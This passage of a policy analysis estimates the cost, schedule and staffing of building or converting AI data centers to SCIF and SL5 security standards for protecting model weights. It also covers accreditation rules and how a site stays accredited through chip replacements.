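The most promising remedy is to use ordinary labor for the shell and outdoor plant, and controlled labor inside. This requires a clear boundary with one guarded entrance, and separate contracts for the two kinds of work. Much of a data hall counts as finishing work, so the saving depends on how much equipment the layout places outside the perimeter. If the transformers, chillers and pumps are outside, their installers don't need to enter. If that reduced the inside workforce from 2,000 to 500, a 9 percent observation rate would require 45 observers instead of 180.

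Better drawings would reduce the need for specialist contractors. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME 2026) advises designers to have contractors "build to the drawings" rather than to ICD 705. An ordinary drywall crew can follow a detailed drawing of how to seal a joint, but can't be expected to work out the method from a government specification. Mistakes behind finished wallboard are expensive to correct.

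Prefabricated shielded rooms would move some of the skilled work to a factory, where a smaller and steadier workforce could build many copies. Vetting those workers would be much easier than vetting everyone who passes through a construction site. But the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims that their modules are ready to accredit may be inaccurate, and its security standards apply wherever the fabrication happens. Day & Zimmermann's technicians inspect prefabricated items off site, so modules move some of the inspection work but don't eliminate it. A tampered design or component could also end up in every module the factory ships. I still expect modules to help with shielded doors, pipe openings and small enclosures for keys, where the work is repetitive and hard to do well on site.

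Escorts let uncleared people work in sensitive places, but escorting takes many cleared people. With one escort for every five workers, a crew of 500 would need 100 escorts. The SL5 draft makes escorts harder to find, because only people vetted as custodians of model weights may act as escorts in a Red Zone. An unfinished hall with no protected information isn't a Red Zone by the draft's definition, so the rule needn't apply to the first phase of construction. It would apply if crews had to enter an operating hall to connect a new one. A temporary wall between the two halls would cost much less than 100 escorts.

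The obvious way to fix the shortage of observers is to train more. The Cheyenne advertisement suggests that someone with a clearance and some knowledge of construction can learn on the job, and former military engineers and guards are good candidates. A lab without access to government clearances could recruit retired technicians to train its own staff. The lab would need to start before the design was finished, because inspections begin with the trenches and slabs at the start of construction.

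## How long would a secure campus take compared with an ordinary one?

Building to SCIF standards might delay the opening of a gigawatt campus by about three months if the security work starts early and goes well, or by about two and a half years if it starts late and goes badly. Both figures are estimates, because nobody has published a timetable for a secure AI campus. They combine fairly well-documented dates for ordinary AI campuses with a few figures for SCIFs, some of which come from firms with a commercial interest.

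### How fast ordinary campuses go up

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or building work, and the start of operation from the first sign that the site is drawing power or has a finished building with power and cooling. Without better evidence, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working building. It also records when a site reaches a gigawatt of total facility power, which happens before it reaches a gigawatt of IT power.

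Two large campuses took about the same time to open their first buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that crews were clearing land in Indiana in February 2024 and that seven buildings were running in June 2025, a little over 16 months later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 16 months for the first building at the Texas campus.

The fastest case is xAI's site in Memphis, where the first cluster was running less than eight months after land clearing began, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The company started with an existing building, so it didn't have to build a shell.

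Microsoft's two Fairwater sites took much longer. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 30 months for the first pair of buildings at Fayetteville, Georgia. In Wisconsin, clearing began in July 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Oladimeji (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the first building there was operational in June 2026.

| Campus | Clearing began | First operation | Months | Gigawatt of facility power | Months from clearing |
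|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | By June 2026 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | November 2026 (estimate) | 29 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | Not reached | |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | By June 2026 | 35 | Not reached | |

The dates when Colossus 2 and New Carlisle reach a gigawatt come from multiplying Epoch AI's estimates of IT power by its usual factors of 1.4 and 1.2. For Abilene, Epoch gives 147 megawatts of facility power per building, so the campus passes a gigawatt with its last two buildings. These dates are approximate, since Epoch expects only about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

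Ordinary campuses also run late. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would pass a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were up to four months late. Fayetteville stopped at 636 megawatts of IT power, with no further growth projected. The fifth site, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, had 471 megawatts of IT power in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects that it will reach its full 1,022 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028.

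Newer projects don't look any faster. Five Stargate sites began construction between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI projects that all will be complete in the last quarter of 2028, about three years later. They are planned at 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts each.

### Published times for SCIFs

SCIF builders and advisers publish much rougher figures. Adamo Security says even the smallest project very rarely takes less than six months from bidding to moving in, including government approval, permits, construction and accreditation. Plante Moran says accreditation takes 6 to 18 months for most facilities, not counting planning and construction.

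Plante Moran includes design reviews in accreditation, and those happen before construction, so some of its 6 to 18 months must overlap with the planning it says it excludes. That may partly explain why these claims look inconsistent. Commercial interests could also widen the gap, since Adamo sells construction and Plante Moran promotes renting.

| Source | What the time covers | Size | Duration |
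|---|---|---|---|
| Adamo Security | Bidding to move-in | The smallest projects | Rarely under 6 months |
| Plante Moran | Accreditation, including design reviews | Not given | 6 to 18 months |
| Plante Moran | Construction and accreditation | Not given | Can be several years |
| Oak Ridge plan | Hiring designers to choosing a builder | 329,000 sq ft | 11 months |
| NSA's Utah Data Center | Construction to completion | 1 to 1.5 million sq ft | About 4 to 5 years |
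| DCSA average | Authorizing a contractor's computer system | Far smaller than an AI cluster | 64 days |

No published averages appear to exist for SCIF design or construction alone. The Oak Ridge and Utah figures come from projects of a more relevant size, but Oak Ridge's dates are only planned, and Utah's include a year of delay from electrical failures.

### Two schedules side by side

The ordinary schedule here follows Abilene, with eight months added at the start for design, permits and power contracts. The eight months come from Fayetteville, which the developer, QTS, unveiled in August 2022, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Clearing began the following April. QTS must have done some planning before the announcement, so other projects could easily need longer than eight months.

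The first shell at Abilene took six months, according to Cleanview. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, about 13 months after clearing began, while interior work continued. The building was fully operational three months later.

A secure building allows less of this overlap, because classified servers normally have to wait for accreditation. The next table lists the security steps, when each happens, and how many months it delays the opening of the first building. The delays are assumptions, since no project has published these figures.

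| Security step | When it happens | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, TEMPEST review, approval of the design and security plan | First, alongside permits and power contracts | 0 | 6 |
| Checking workers and searching deliveries | Alongside shell construction | 0 | 2 |
| Building and inspecting walls, shielding and sealed openings | During interior work | 1 | 4 |
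| Keeping servers out until all interior work ends | During interior work | 0 | 3 |
| Final inspection and accreditation | After the perimeter is finished, before servers arrive | 1 | 9 |
| Computer authorization | Last, partly alongside server installation | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **30** |

In the favorable case, the owner knows from the beginning who will accredit the site and gets every early approval within the eight months that permits take anyway. Enough observers are available when construction starts. Inspectors check each wall before workers close it, so the final inspection takes only a month. The accrediting official then grants interim accreditation, which allows servers to be installed while some interior work continues. Whoever authorizes the computers starts reviewing them during installation and needs one more month at the end.

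The unfavorable case starts with a six-month delay because the owner finds an accrediting official late and has to change the design. Adamo Security warns that the official can't approve a final design until it reflects the risk assessment, and that a company that builds without approval does so at its own risk. Searches then slow work on the shell, and a shortage of shielding installers slows work on the interior. Accreditation takes 18 months, the top of Plante Moran's range, and half of that time comes after construction ends. Computer authorization takes about three times the DCSA average.

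Adding these delays to the Abilene schedule gives the following dates, in months after the decision to build:

| Milestone | Ordinary | Secure, favorable | Secure, unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| First shell complete | 14 | 14 | 22 |
| First servers arrive | 21 | 23 | 45 |
| First building operating | 24 | 27 | 54 |
| All eight buildings operating | 37 | 40 | 67 |

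The unfavorable schedule allows 40 months from land clearing to the first working building. That is less than Utah's four to five years, so it isn't unreasonably pessimistic for a government project. A private lab that accredits itself could probably avoid most of the nine months of accreditation, but it would lose the independent check.

The early approvals matter most because they determine much of what follows. *Concept to Clearance*, a conference session led by staff of the engineering firm AECOM and summarized by SAME, puts the construction security plan and TEMPEST countermeasures in "pre-planning", before the building's layout.

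A new edition of the rules could also disrupt a long project. Adamo says the specification changes every few years and building to an old version is not acceptable. A revision of ICD 705 is already on the way, so a campus that takes three years to build could easily start under one edition and finish under another. The owner should ask the accrediting official to agree in writing which version applies to each building.

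### When power takes longest

Security work delays a campus only if everything else is ready first. At many sites, the last thing to arrive is electricity.

Suppose the first building's power isn't available until month 40. An ordinary building could have its servers in place by then, but couldn't run them until the power arrived. In the favorable case, the secure building would also be waiting for power, and might open only a month after the ordinary one, to allow for final checks on running computers. In the unfavorable case, the secure building would still open in month 54, but that would be 14 months after the ordinary one instead of 30.

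Developers are trying hard to avoid waits like this. The gas plants at some Stargate sites, for example, are meant to avoid the queue for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI. But a gas plant also takes time to build. Crusoe, which is building Abilene, ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024, according to Cleanview, and the on-site plant didn't look complete in satellite images until March 2026. Abilene could open its first two buildings before then because it already had a 200-megawatt substation.

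Security steps are much more likely to lengthen the overall schedule where power is ready early. If a company could repeat xAI's eight months from land clearing to first operation, a three-month security delay would lengthen that period by more than a third. Security approvals required before construction could add more time, because the company would spend little time on permits or power contracts that could overlap with them.

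A secure site may not be able to use some of the fastest building methods. Meta has put part of its Prometheus data center in weatherproof tents, which lack the hard walls, floor and ceiling that a SCIF perimeter needs. Meta would have to build a secure room inside the tent, which would use up much of the time saved.

Security inspections could also delay a campus whose buildings open in stages. Abilene's eight buildings open over about 13 months, an average of less than two months apart. If one inspection team needed three months for each building and could work on only one at a time, the eighth would open 21 months after the first instead of about 13, even if every building passed on the first attempt. A second team would remove the bottleneck, if the owner could find one.

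An unexpected problem with computer authorization would leave the chips idle after they arrived. The owner should therefore have the first few racks authorized early, in a small accredited room, and use the same configuration in the large halls. The official would still have to examine each hall's network and software, but would already have seen most of the design.

### Could a lab reach SL5 within six months?

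The SL5 Task Force's target is for a lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. This assumes that the secure site already exists. Thiergart and colleagues say that the lab must also have bought its hardware and have the necessary staff and skills in place, because it can't add staff, skills or a building at short notice.

Amazon has already put up 18 buildings at New Carlisle, but Epoch estimates that the next 14 will still likely take 22 months from visible foundations to operation. A secure expansion of the same size would probably take longer, however urgent it was.

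For the six-month target to be credible, a lab would need at least the following before it made the decision:

- finished and inspected secure walls, with any shielding and filters already in place
- enough power and cooling
- construction records that an accrediting official would accept
- chips with the required security features, or an agreed alternative
- vetted staff who had practiced working under the restrictions

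In the favorable schedule, the first building's perimeter is complete in month 22. Final inspection, server installation and computer authorization take another five months, so a lab starting from that point could just meet the six-month target. In the unfavorable schedule, computer authorization alone takes all six months. Plante Moran's shortest accreditation time would also take all six, unless the lab had already finished the design reviews and most of the inspections.

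A lab waiting to see whether it needed SL5 would probably use a finished hall for ordinary work rather than leave it empty. That would avoid the three months of server installation, but someone would later have to check what had happened inside. If hundreds of unvetted technicians had worked there for two years, the lab might need to search the hall for hidden devices and check thousands of servers for tampering. It would be better to enforce the entry rules from the first day and leave only the network restrictions for later, although this would give up part of the convenience of waiting.

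The chips may be harder to prepare than the building. Thiergart and colleagues say the hardware security features they want take years to develop, and that labs have to talk to chip vendors while the product is still being designed. If those features are missing when the lab decides to activate SL5, finishing the building on time won't make up for them.

The 2028 or 2029 date is also tight. On the favorable schedule, a lab that decided in January 2027 to build a new campus could finish the first building's perimeter in November 2028 and open the building in April 2029. The last building's perimeter would be ready around December 2029, and the whole campus would open in May 2030. On the unfavorable schedule, the first building would open in July 2031.

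The target is therefore feasible for one or two buildings, but only barely for a gigawatt campus, and only if the lab decides soon. A single Abilene building has about 103 megawatts of IT power, which might be enough to run a protected model but is small for frontier training. Thiergart and colleagues also note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. If that happens on schedule, the situation SL5 is mainly meant for could arrive before most of the secure campus is ready.

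Developers have already designed many of the buildings that will open in 2028. Four of the five largest planned campuses on Epoch AI's list are due for completion that year, and all of them are under construction. A lab that wanted one of them ready for SL5 would need to change the plans for its later buildings very soon.

### What an urgent government order could speed up

A government that considered a secure campus urgent could shorten the approvals more easily than the construction. Of the 30 added months in the unfavorable case, 21 come from early approvals, accreditation and computer authorization. The government could immediately assign an accrediting official and a TEMPEST specialist to the site, put the project ahead of others, and have reviewers work on site instead of waiting for documents. The official could also grant interim accreditation, which might recover the three months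 lost by keeping servers out during interior work.

The order might shorten the ordinary part of the schedule too. Faster permits could reduce the eight months before construction, and priority for a grid connection could help a site that would otherwise wait years. But that priority would push other sites back in the queue, and it wouldn't add any power lines.

Construction is harder to speed up. Workers still have to pour foundations, put up steel, pull cables, install pipes and test them. More shifts can speed up some of this, but every extra shift in a secure area also needs observers. Factories have to build the transformers and turbines, and the government can get them sooner mainly by taking those meant for other buyers. Testing shielding in a very large hall could take thousands of readings. A bigger team could collect them faster, but skipping any would leave less evidence that the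 shield works.

An order could also waive some requirements, which would save the most time but leave the site less secure or less thoroughly checked. It would be reasonable to waive soundproofing in a server hall. Skipping the inspection of a wall before workers close it would be a poor trade, because it saves only a few days.

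## Can an existing data center be converted, or is a new campus needed?

An owner could probably convert an existing data hall to SCIF standards, but would have to remove the servers and lose the use of the hall for roughly one to two and a half years. The lost computing could cost more than the construction. Nobody appears to have published an account of converting a large AI hall, so these estimates are based on the rules for new SCIFs, experience with office renovations, and the schedules in the previous section.

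### What conversion changes

The table shows which changes builders could make while the servers keep running. These classifications are judgments based on the ICD 705 and SL5 requirements, not on completed projects.

| Feature | When it can change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, gates and guard posts | While servers run | They stand outside the hall |
| Entry vestibules | Mostly while servers run | Builders can put one up outside an existing door and connect it last |
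| Protected cable routes between buildings | While servers run | Crews can lay new conduit beside the old |
| Walls and ceiling | With the hall empty | Pipes, trays and cooling units block access, and drilling makes dust |
| Floor slab | With the hall empty | A sound slab may pass, but adding metal means clearing everything off it |
| Pipe and duct openings | With the hall empty | Crews have to drain the cooling system |
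| Power filters | With the hall empty | Crews have to cut the supply |
| Cables inside the hall | With the hall empty | Separating protected cables from others disconnects the racks |
| Distance to the fence or road | Only by buying land | The hall can't move |
| Records of the original construction | Never | Nobody can go back and watch the builders |

The ceiling could be particularly difficult. Three layers of wallboard weigh about 7 pounds per square foot, so hanging them over a 500,000-square-foot hall would add about 1,750 tons to a roof that already holds up pipes and cable trays. If the roof couldn't take the weight, the builder would need a separate frame inside the hall.

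Shielding can make up for some missing distance against eavesdropping, but not against a truck or an armed attacker. A receiver 50 meters from the equipment picks up about 16 dB more signal than one at 300 meters, so another 16 dB of shielding would cancel the difference.

The old servers may not be worth keeping. Harris and Harris warn about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of them. An attacker who tampered with these chips could still have access to the server after its drives were wiped. If unvetted technicians had worked on thousands of servers, the owner might prefer to sell them and install new ones under supervision.

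### The order of the work

Planning can go ahead while the hall is in use. The owner finds someone to accredit the site, arranges a TEMPEST review, and surveys the building, including the spaces behind finished walls. Once the design is approved, the owner orders the parts that take longest to arrive. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* gives lead times of up to a year for sound-rated doors and power filters, so emptying the hall before their delivery dates are firm could be expensive.

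Operators then move their work elsewhere and remove the servers and drives. Crews strip out raised floors, ceiling panels and cabling near the perimeter, and security staff search the exposed structure. Builders can then construct the new perimeter, bring the pipes and power lines back through treated openings, and test the shielding. Operators bring the servers back after the facility is accredited, and the servers need their own authorization before protected work starts.

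Suppose it takes six months to empty, search and rebuild the hall if all goes well, and 12 if it doesn't. Final inspection, server installation and computer authorization would add five to 18 months, as in the earlier schedules. The hall would therefore be out of use for 11 to 30 months. With 12 to 18 months of preparation beforehand, the whole conversion would take 23 to 48 months, compared with 27 to 54 for the first building on a new secure campus.

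The outage could cost more than the added security. One of the eight buildings at Abilene has about 103 megawatts of IT power and up to 500,000 square feet. At $650 million a month per gigawatt, leaving the building and its chips idle would cost about $67 million a month, or $0.7 billion to $2.0 billion over the whole outage. The security premium for the same building, at $400 to $1,400 per square foot, would be $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion.

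Converting the data center when its chips are due for replacement anyway could avoid most of that loss. The owner would then lose only the use of the building, which costs about $13 million a month at Epoch's rate, or roughly $150 million over 11 months.

### The argument for building new

In their April 2025 report for Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris argue that a national superintelligence project needs a new data center with security designed in from the start. They spoke to more than 100 specialists and toured an AI data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. An AI security expert who works with frontier labs told them that moving from SL4, the second-highest security level in RAND's scheme, to SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new buildings. Several physical and personnel security experts agreed.

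Harris and Harris are firmest about TEMPEST, concluding that retrofitting existing sites to an appropriate standard "won't be possible" because some defenses depend on the building's layout. That seems too strong as a general rule, since builders can move a duct in an empty hall and add metal to its walls. It is more convincing for a hall that has to keep running, or one close to a public road with no room for a heavier shell. The report describes no failed conversion, though the redacted passages may contain better evidence.

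Their concern about tampered equipment is a weaker reason to build a new campus. They report that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors. A former intelligence official told them that only full control of the supply chain, from mining to installation, would guarantee safety. A new campus lets the owner choose suppliers and watch the installation, but many parts would still come from the same factories.

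Some of what Harris and Harris found on the tour favors improving existing sites. The operators identified an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. According to one of them, simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack. Harris and Harris want the government to encourage quick retrofits as well as new prototypes, starting with as little as one GPU, though they expect some or all of these projects to fall short of full security.

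Thiergart and colleagues write that the capabilities needed for SL5 "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent." They mean hardware and staff skills as well as buildings. A 23-month conversion would not help a lab that had six months to activate SL5, but a lab that started two or three years ahead might finish in time. The draft calls for TEMPEST protection to be engineered into construction "to the maximum extent practicable", which doesn't clearly rule out adding it later.

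### The argument for conversion

An existing campus already has electricity. Energy specialists told Harris and Harris that a new gas plant of several hundred megawatts would take five to seven years, or a little over two if the government removed permitting and supply obstacles. Some developers have been faster. At Abilene, the on-site plant looked complete 15 months after the turbine order. But if a lab can't get power for a new site before 2030, conversion may be the only way to have a secure hall sooner.

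Conversion is also much easier if the lab needs only a small secure area. The 20,000-square-foot enclave from the earlier example would cost $12 million to $15 million at the average renovation price of $600 to $750 per square foot. Converting only a set of racks wouldn't satisfy the SL5 draft, because everything else on the protected network also has to be in a Red Zone.

Builders have plenty of experience at this smaller scale. Bryan Construction says it has built more than 100 SCIFs since 1998, with nearly 1.7 million square feet of classified space, and that gutting an existing room "down to the studs" is sometimes the smarter choice. The company sells this work and doesn't say how many of its projects were renovations. Its SCIFs average about 17,000 square feet, close to the size of the small enclave. One Abilene building is about 30 times as large and needs far more power and cooling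 than an office suite.

### CoreWeave and Leidos

On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, announced a plan to run its cloud platform in SCIF-accredited data centers with the defense contractor Leidos. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the customers will be US intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. CoreWeave will provide the platform, and Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and connecting it to the agencies' work. Neither company appears to have announced a site, a power capacity or an opening date.

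The plan seems to be to put commercial hardware into accredited buildings rather than to get CoreWeave's existing data centers accredited. If it succeeds, it will show that an AI cloud can operate under SCIF rules, but it may provide little evidence about how to convert a commercial hall. The scale is also likely to be modest. The NSA's Utah Data Center, one of the largest classified computing sites with published figures, uses 65 megawatts, so taking over its entire supply would give CoreWeave 6.5 percent of a gigawatt.

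An AI lab that knows how to run a cluster but has never dealt with an accrediting official could hire a contractor that has, much as CoreWeave has done. The lab would still need a classified contract to get official accreditation.

The Defense Department has been encouraging wider use of shared classified facilities. According to NISPPAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), a pilot program lets small contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a provider's systems without building their own facilities. A lab might be able to rent space from such a provider for government work, but the program doesn't provide space for a commercial training run.

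### The revision of ICD 705

Owners of older SCIFs face pressure to meet existing rules and must also prepare for new ones. Trade sources often confuse the two.

The January 2025 memorandum that set the end-of-2028 deadline concerned the existing rules. It covered the Defense Department's special access program facilities as well as SCIFs (Security Industry Association, 2026). The new rules are a separate project. In May 2025, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the office planned to revise all 14 chapters of the technical specification and was looking to upgrade the whole 705 series (NISPPAC, *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting*, 2025).

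Some firms already describe the new rules as if they were in force. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) claims that "new" guidelines require at least 40 dB of attenuation from 10 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz and testing by a third party. Stolley and colleagues also describe shielding as compulsory.

The official documents don't support these claims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's technical amendment to ICD 705 covers the creation of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, not shielding. The current specification dates from 2021, and in March 2026 an industry representative was still expecting the new ICS 705-1. Outside testing isn't mandatory everywhere either. The CIA told NISPPAC that it gives TEMPEST approval without tests to spaces built to its standards. The 40 dB figure may come from a particular agency or an early draft.

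The 2028 deadline is now less certain. Cushman & Wakefield reports that on May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew its requirement for a plan of action and milestones, which many contractors had used to schedule upgrades for 2028. It says that individual sponsors now set the schedule and there is no uniform deadline. But the Security Industry Association and Fisher, both writing in July, still gave the end of 2028 as the date. The agency could have dropped the planning requirement without changing the deadline, which would explain the disagreement. The text of the May memo doesn't appear to be public, so an owner would have to ask its sponsor whether the deadline still applies.

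A hall converted under today's rules may need more work if the rules change. Cushman & Wakefield says the government has said explicitly that existing accreditation won't exempt a site from future requirements. An industry representative also warned NISPPAC that a draft TEMPEST risk tool tended to rate every scenario as high risk, which would force companies to overspend on retrofits.

Renovation can bring stricter requirements. According to Adamo Security, a July 2023 Navy message requires approved radio shielding whenever a Navy SCIF is renovated. Other agencies may decide differently. An industry representative complained to NISPPAC (2024) that the government had no government-wide policy for applying ICD 705 and TEMPEST.

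These deadlines don't bind a lab that only wants to guard its own models. The new edition still matters to that lab, because the SL5 draft refers to version 1.5 of the specification and suggests that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705.

### Leased buildings

Many AI companies rent their data halls, and a tenant may need the landlord's consent to rebuild the walls. Stolley and colleagues advise tenants to check what alterations the lease allows and how long it has left, and suggest that landlords consider requiring tenants to restore the space when the lease ends. Their advice is sensible even if they are wrong about which rules apply. They also expect tenants to move out during the work, and say that retrofitting may cost more than a complete rebuild.

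The tenant would also keep paying rent on the empty hall during the conversion, unless the landlord agreed to a reduction. At SB Energy's Austin site, where the expected rent is about $14 million a month, an 11-month conversion would cost about $153 million in rent. That would be hard to justify with only a few years left on the lease.

A landlord might welcome the work if other tenants would pay more for a secure hall, but it might also worry about being left with heavy walls and awkward pipework that no other tenant wants. The lease should specify who pays for upgrades if the standard changes, and whether the tenant can leave if the building can't meet it. For a new lease, the parties can negotiate these terms before either spends money on construction.

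### Three routes compared

The next table assumes a hall the size of one Abilene building. Ordinary construction would cost about $1.2 billion, excluding servers, at Epoch's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt. Security adds $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion on every route. Conversion also involves demolition and repairs, whose costs are not in the table.

| Route | Cost per building, excluding servers | Outage | Time to first secure hall | Main remaining risk |
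|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversion | $0.2 to $0.7 billion, plus $0.7 to $2.0 billion if chips and building sit idle | 11 to 30 months per building | 23 to 48 months | Hidden devices, missing records and too little distance from the fence |
| New secure hall on an existing campus | Up to $1.4 to $1.9 billion | Short, unless an old hall must give up its power | Up to 27 to 54 months | Unvetted workers nearby and shared power or cooling |
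| New campus | $1.4 to $1.9 billion | None | 27 to 54 months, or longer if power is late | Late power and tampered equipment |

Full conversion looks worst for an entire campus. Emptying all eight Abilene buildings at once would cost about $540 million a month, or $5.9 billion over 11 months. Converting them one at a time would take more than seven years even if each outage lasted only 11 months. By then the first building might need work again to meet a newer standard.

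The $1.2 billion for ordinary construction isn't a security cost if the lab needs another building anyway. In that case, a new secure hall on an existing campus seems the best choice, because the older halls can keep running and the new one may be able to use the same substation. Its designers would need to keep visitors and maintenance crews for the other halls away from it, and give it power and cooling that a fault in those halls couldn't shut down.

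Conversion makes more sense for a lab that isn't expanding and has a hall full of aging chips. A new campus is better for a lab whose current sites are too exposed, or for one that needs a very large training cluster, which might not fit beside its existing halls. A lab could also do both, converting a small room for stored weights now and training staff there while it builds a larger secure hall.

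### Building now and hardening later

A lab that isn't sure it will need SCIF protection could build ordinary halls and make them easier to convert. The best provisions are those that cost little on a drawing but would later require an empty hall or more land:

- **Distance.** Putting the hall in the middle of the site costs little before construction, and leaves room for a second fence and vestibules.
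- **Space and strength.** Clear strips along the walls and above the racks give builders room for a second shell, and a stronger roof can support it.
- **Grouped openings.** If pipes and power lines enter at a few places, crews can treat them there instead of searching the whole wall for holes.
- **Room for filters.** Power filters need floor space, ventilation and a place where technicians can shut off one section of the hall at a time.
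- **A metal layer under the floor.** Builders can install it before they pour the slab, but adding it later means clearing the hall.
- **Supervision and records.** Photographs, delivery logs and lists of workers are cheap to keep during construction and impossible to recreate afterwards.

At an assumed $20 per square foot, a metal floor layer under a 500,000-square-foot hall would cost $10 million. Leaving the finished hall and its chips idle for five days would cost more.

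Some preparation can be worthwhile even if a building is unlikely to be converted. Suppose all these provisions add $30 million to the cost of a building and shorten a later outage by three months. At $67 million a month, they would save about $200 million, so they would be worth buying if the chance of conversion were above 15 percent. A lab that planned to convert during a chip replacement would save less, so less advance spending would be justified.

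Alarms, locks, cameras and shielded racks can usually be left until the lab needs them, because they are fairly easy to add and the rules or products may change in the meantime. The case for installing wall foil now is less clear, because it is cheap to install in an unfinished wall but may not meet a later shielding requirement. Leaving room for another layer would be safer than assuming today's foil will be enough.

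## Can a site stay accredited while its chips are replaced?

A secure AI site should be able to keep its accreditation through ordinary repairs and most changes to its racks and networks. But if a new generation of chips needs different pipes or power lines, the accrediting official may treat the work as a major modification and require the hall to meet the latest edition of the rules. Buildings outlast several generations of chips, so most owners will face this problem more than once.

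### What each change requires

Every SCIF has a security officer, who must immediately tell the accrediting official about any change that affects the SCIF's security. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also requires the officer to inspect the site every year and send the official the results. The official or a deputy inspects the site at least every five years, and sooner if the owner has modified the building or has a poor security record.

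Replacing a failed board with an identical one probably isn't a reportable change, as long as the technician follows the site's written procedures. Those procedures should cover escorts, equipment maintenance and the destruction of protected material, and the accrediting official has to approve every revision. The owner can therefore get the repair procedures approved once, instead of asking before each repair.

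More of the site's paperwork goes out of date when the owner moves racks or reroutes cables. The facility checklist has a box for updates, so the owner can replace only the affected pages. On the TEMPEST checklist, the owner must give the location, manufacturer and model of every machine that processes unencrypted national security information, and the route of every cable, power line and pipe that leaves the SCIF. Large facilities may list their equipment in a spreadsheet. With 100,000 accelerators (the chips that do the AI computing), the owner would need software to keep that list current.

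A larger change can require a new accreditation. ODNI's accreditation standard calls for a site to be reaccredited under the current rules after "major modifications" or a change in the threat or the sensitivity of the work. Training a much more capable model on the same chips could therefore require reaccreditation if it makes the work more sensitive. The standard doesn't define a major modification, and Adamo Security's summary of the 2022 revision lists no change to the reaccreditation rule. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07-V3* (2015) is less strict about areas for special access programs, which "may be required" to meet the whole current standard after a major modification.

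The computers are authorized separately from the building, so changing them can still need approval even if the building stays the same. ICD 705 doesn't set the rules for computer authorization, so the table's entries for it are reasonable expectations.

| Change | Building accreditation | Computer authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a failed part with an identical one | Follow approved procedures; report anything that affects security | Update the inventory and check the part's firmware |
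| Moving racks or changing the network | Update the checklists; the TEMPEST specialist may need to review the new layout | Review the changed connections, and possibly reauthorize part of the system |
| New chips using existing power and cooling connections | Update the checklists and review emissions; the official decides whether the change is major | Probably a new or substantially revised authorization |
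| New chips needing new pipes or power lines | Approve the design, inspect the work and probably reaccredit | Probably a new authorization |

An unnecessary review could be expensive. Suppose 100,000 accelerators use 200 megawatts of IT power, or 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and network. At the earlier figure of $650 million a month per gigawatt, leaving the accelerators and their building idle would cost $130 million a month. If the accelerators had to wait 64 days for authorization, the average for much smaller contractor systems, the delay would cost about $270 million.

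Failing to report a change could be worse. If the accrediting official finds the site's security unsatisfactory, the official can suspend its accreditation. The SCIF then closes until the owner fixes the problem, and all protected material has to move to another SCIF. A lab could carry its model weights on a portable drive to a small accredited room, but it probably couldn't find another secure cluster to run them on.

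### How much repair work there would be

The staffing estimate below uses three assumed repair rates, because failure rates depend on the hardware, its age and how hard the lab runs it. A repair means any visit to replace or reconnect a part, including cables and power supplies. Each takes two hours inside the secure area, and a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year after leave and training. An operator could substitute figures from its own maintenance records.

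The Red Zone rules in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present at all times and the site to log everything an escorted visitor does. The draft doesn't specify whether both people must be at the rack or can be anywhere in the hall. The table therefore shows the staff needed with either one or two custodians (people vetted at the highest level) beside each unvetted technician.

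| Repairs per 100 accelerators per year | Repairs per day | Technician hours per day | Custodian hours per day, with one / two escorts | Full-time custodians, with one / two escorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 16 / 33 | 4 / 8 |
| 10 | 27 | 55 | 55 / 110 | 13 / 25 |
| 30 | 82 | 164 | 164 / 329 | 38 / 75 |

In the middle case, 100,000 accelerators need 10,000 repairs a year, which take 20,000 technician hours. One escort per technician adds 20,000 hours, or about 13 full-time jobs. At $300,000 each, the escorts would cost about $4 million a year, a small part of the $1.7 billion annual cost of 200 megawatts at Epoch's rate.

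The two-person rule, read literally, applies even when nobody is making repairs. At five people per round-the-clock post, each hall would need ten custodians. If the cluster occupied two halls, the 20 custodians would provide 96 hours of coverage a day, more than the 55 hours of single escorts in the middle case. They could do most of the escorting if repairs were spread evenly. But repairs might cluster, because several servers could fail at once or a vendor's specialist might be available only in the afternoon.

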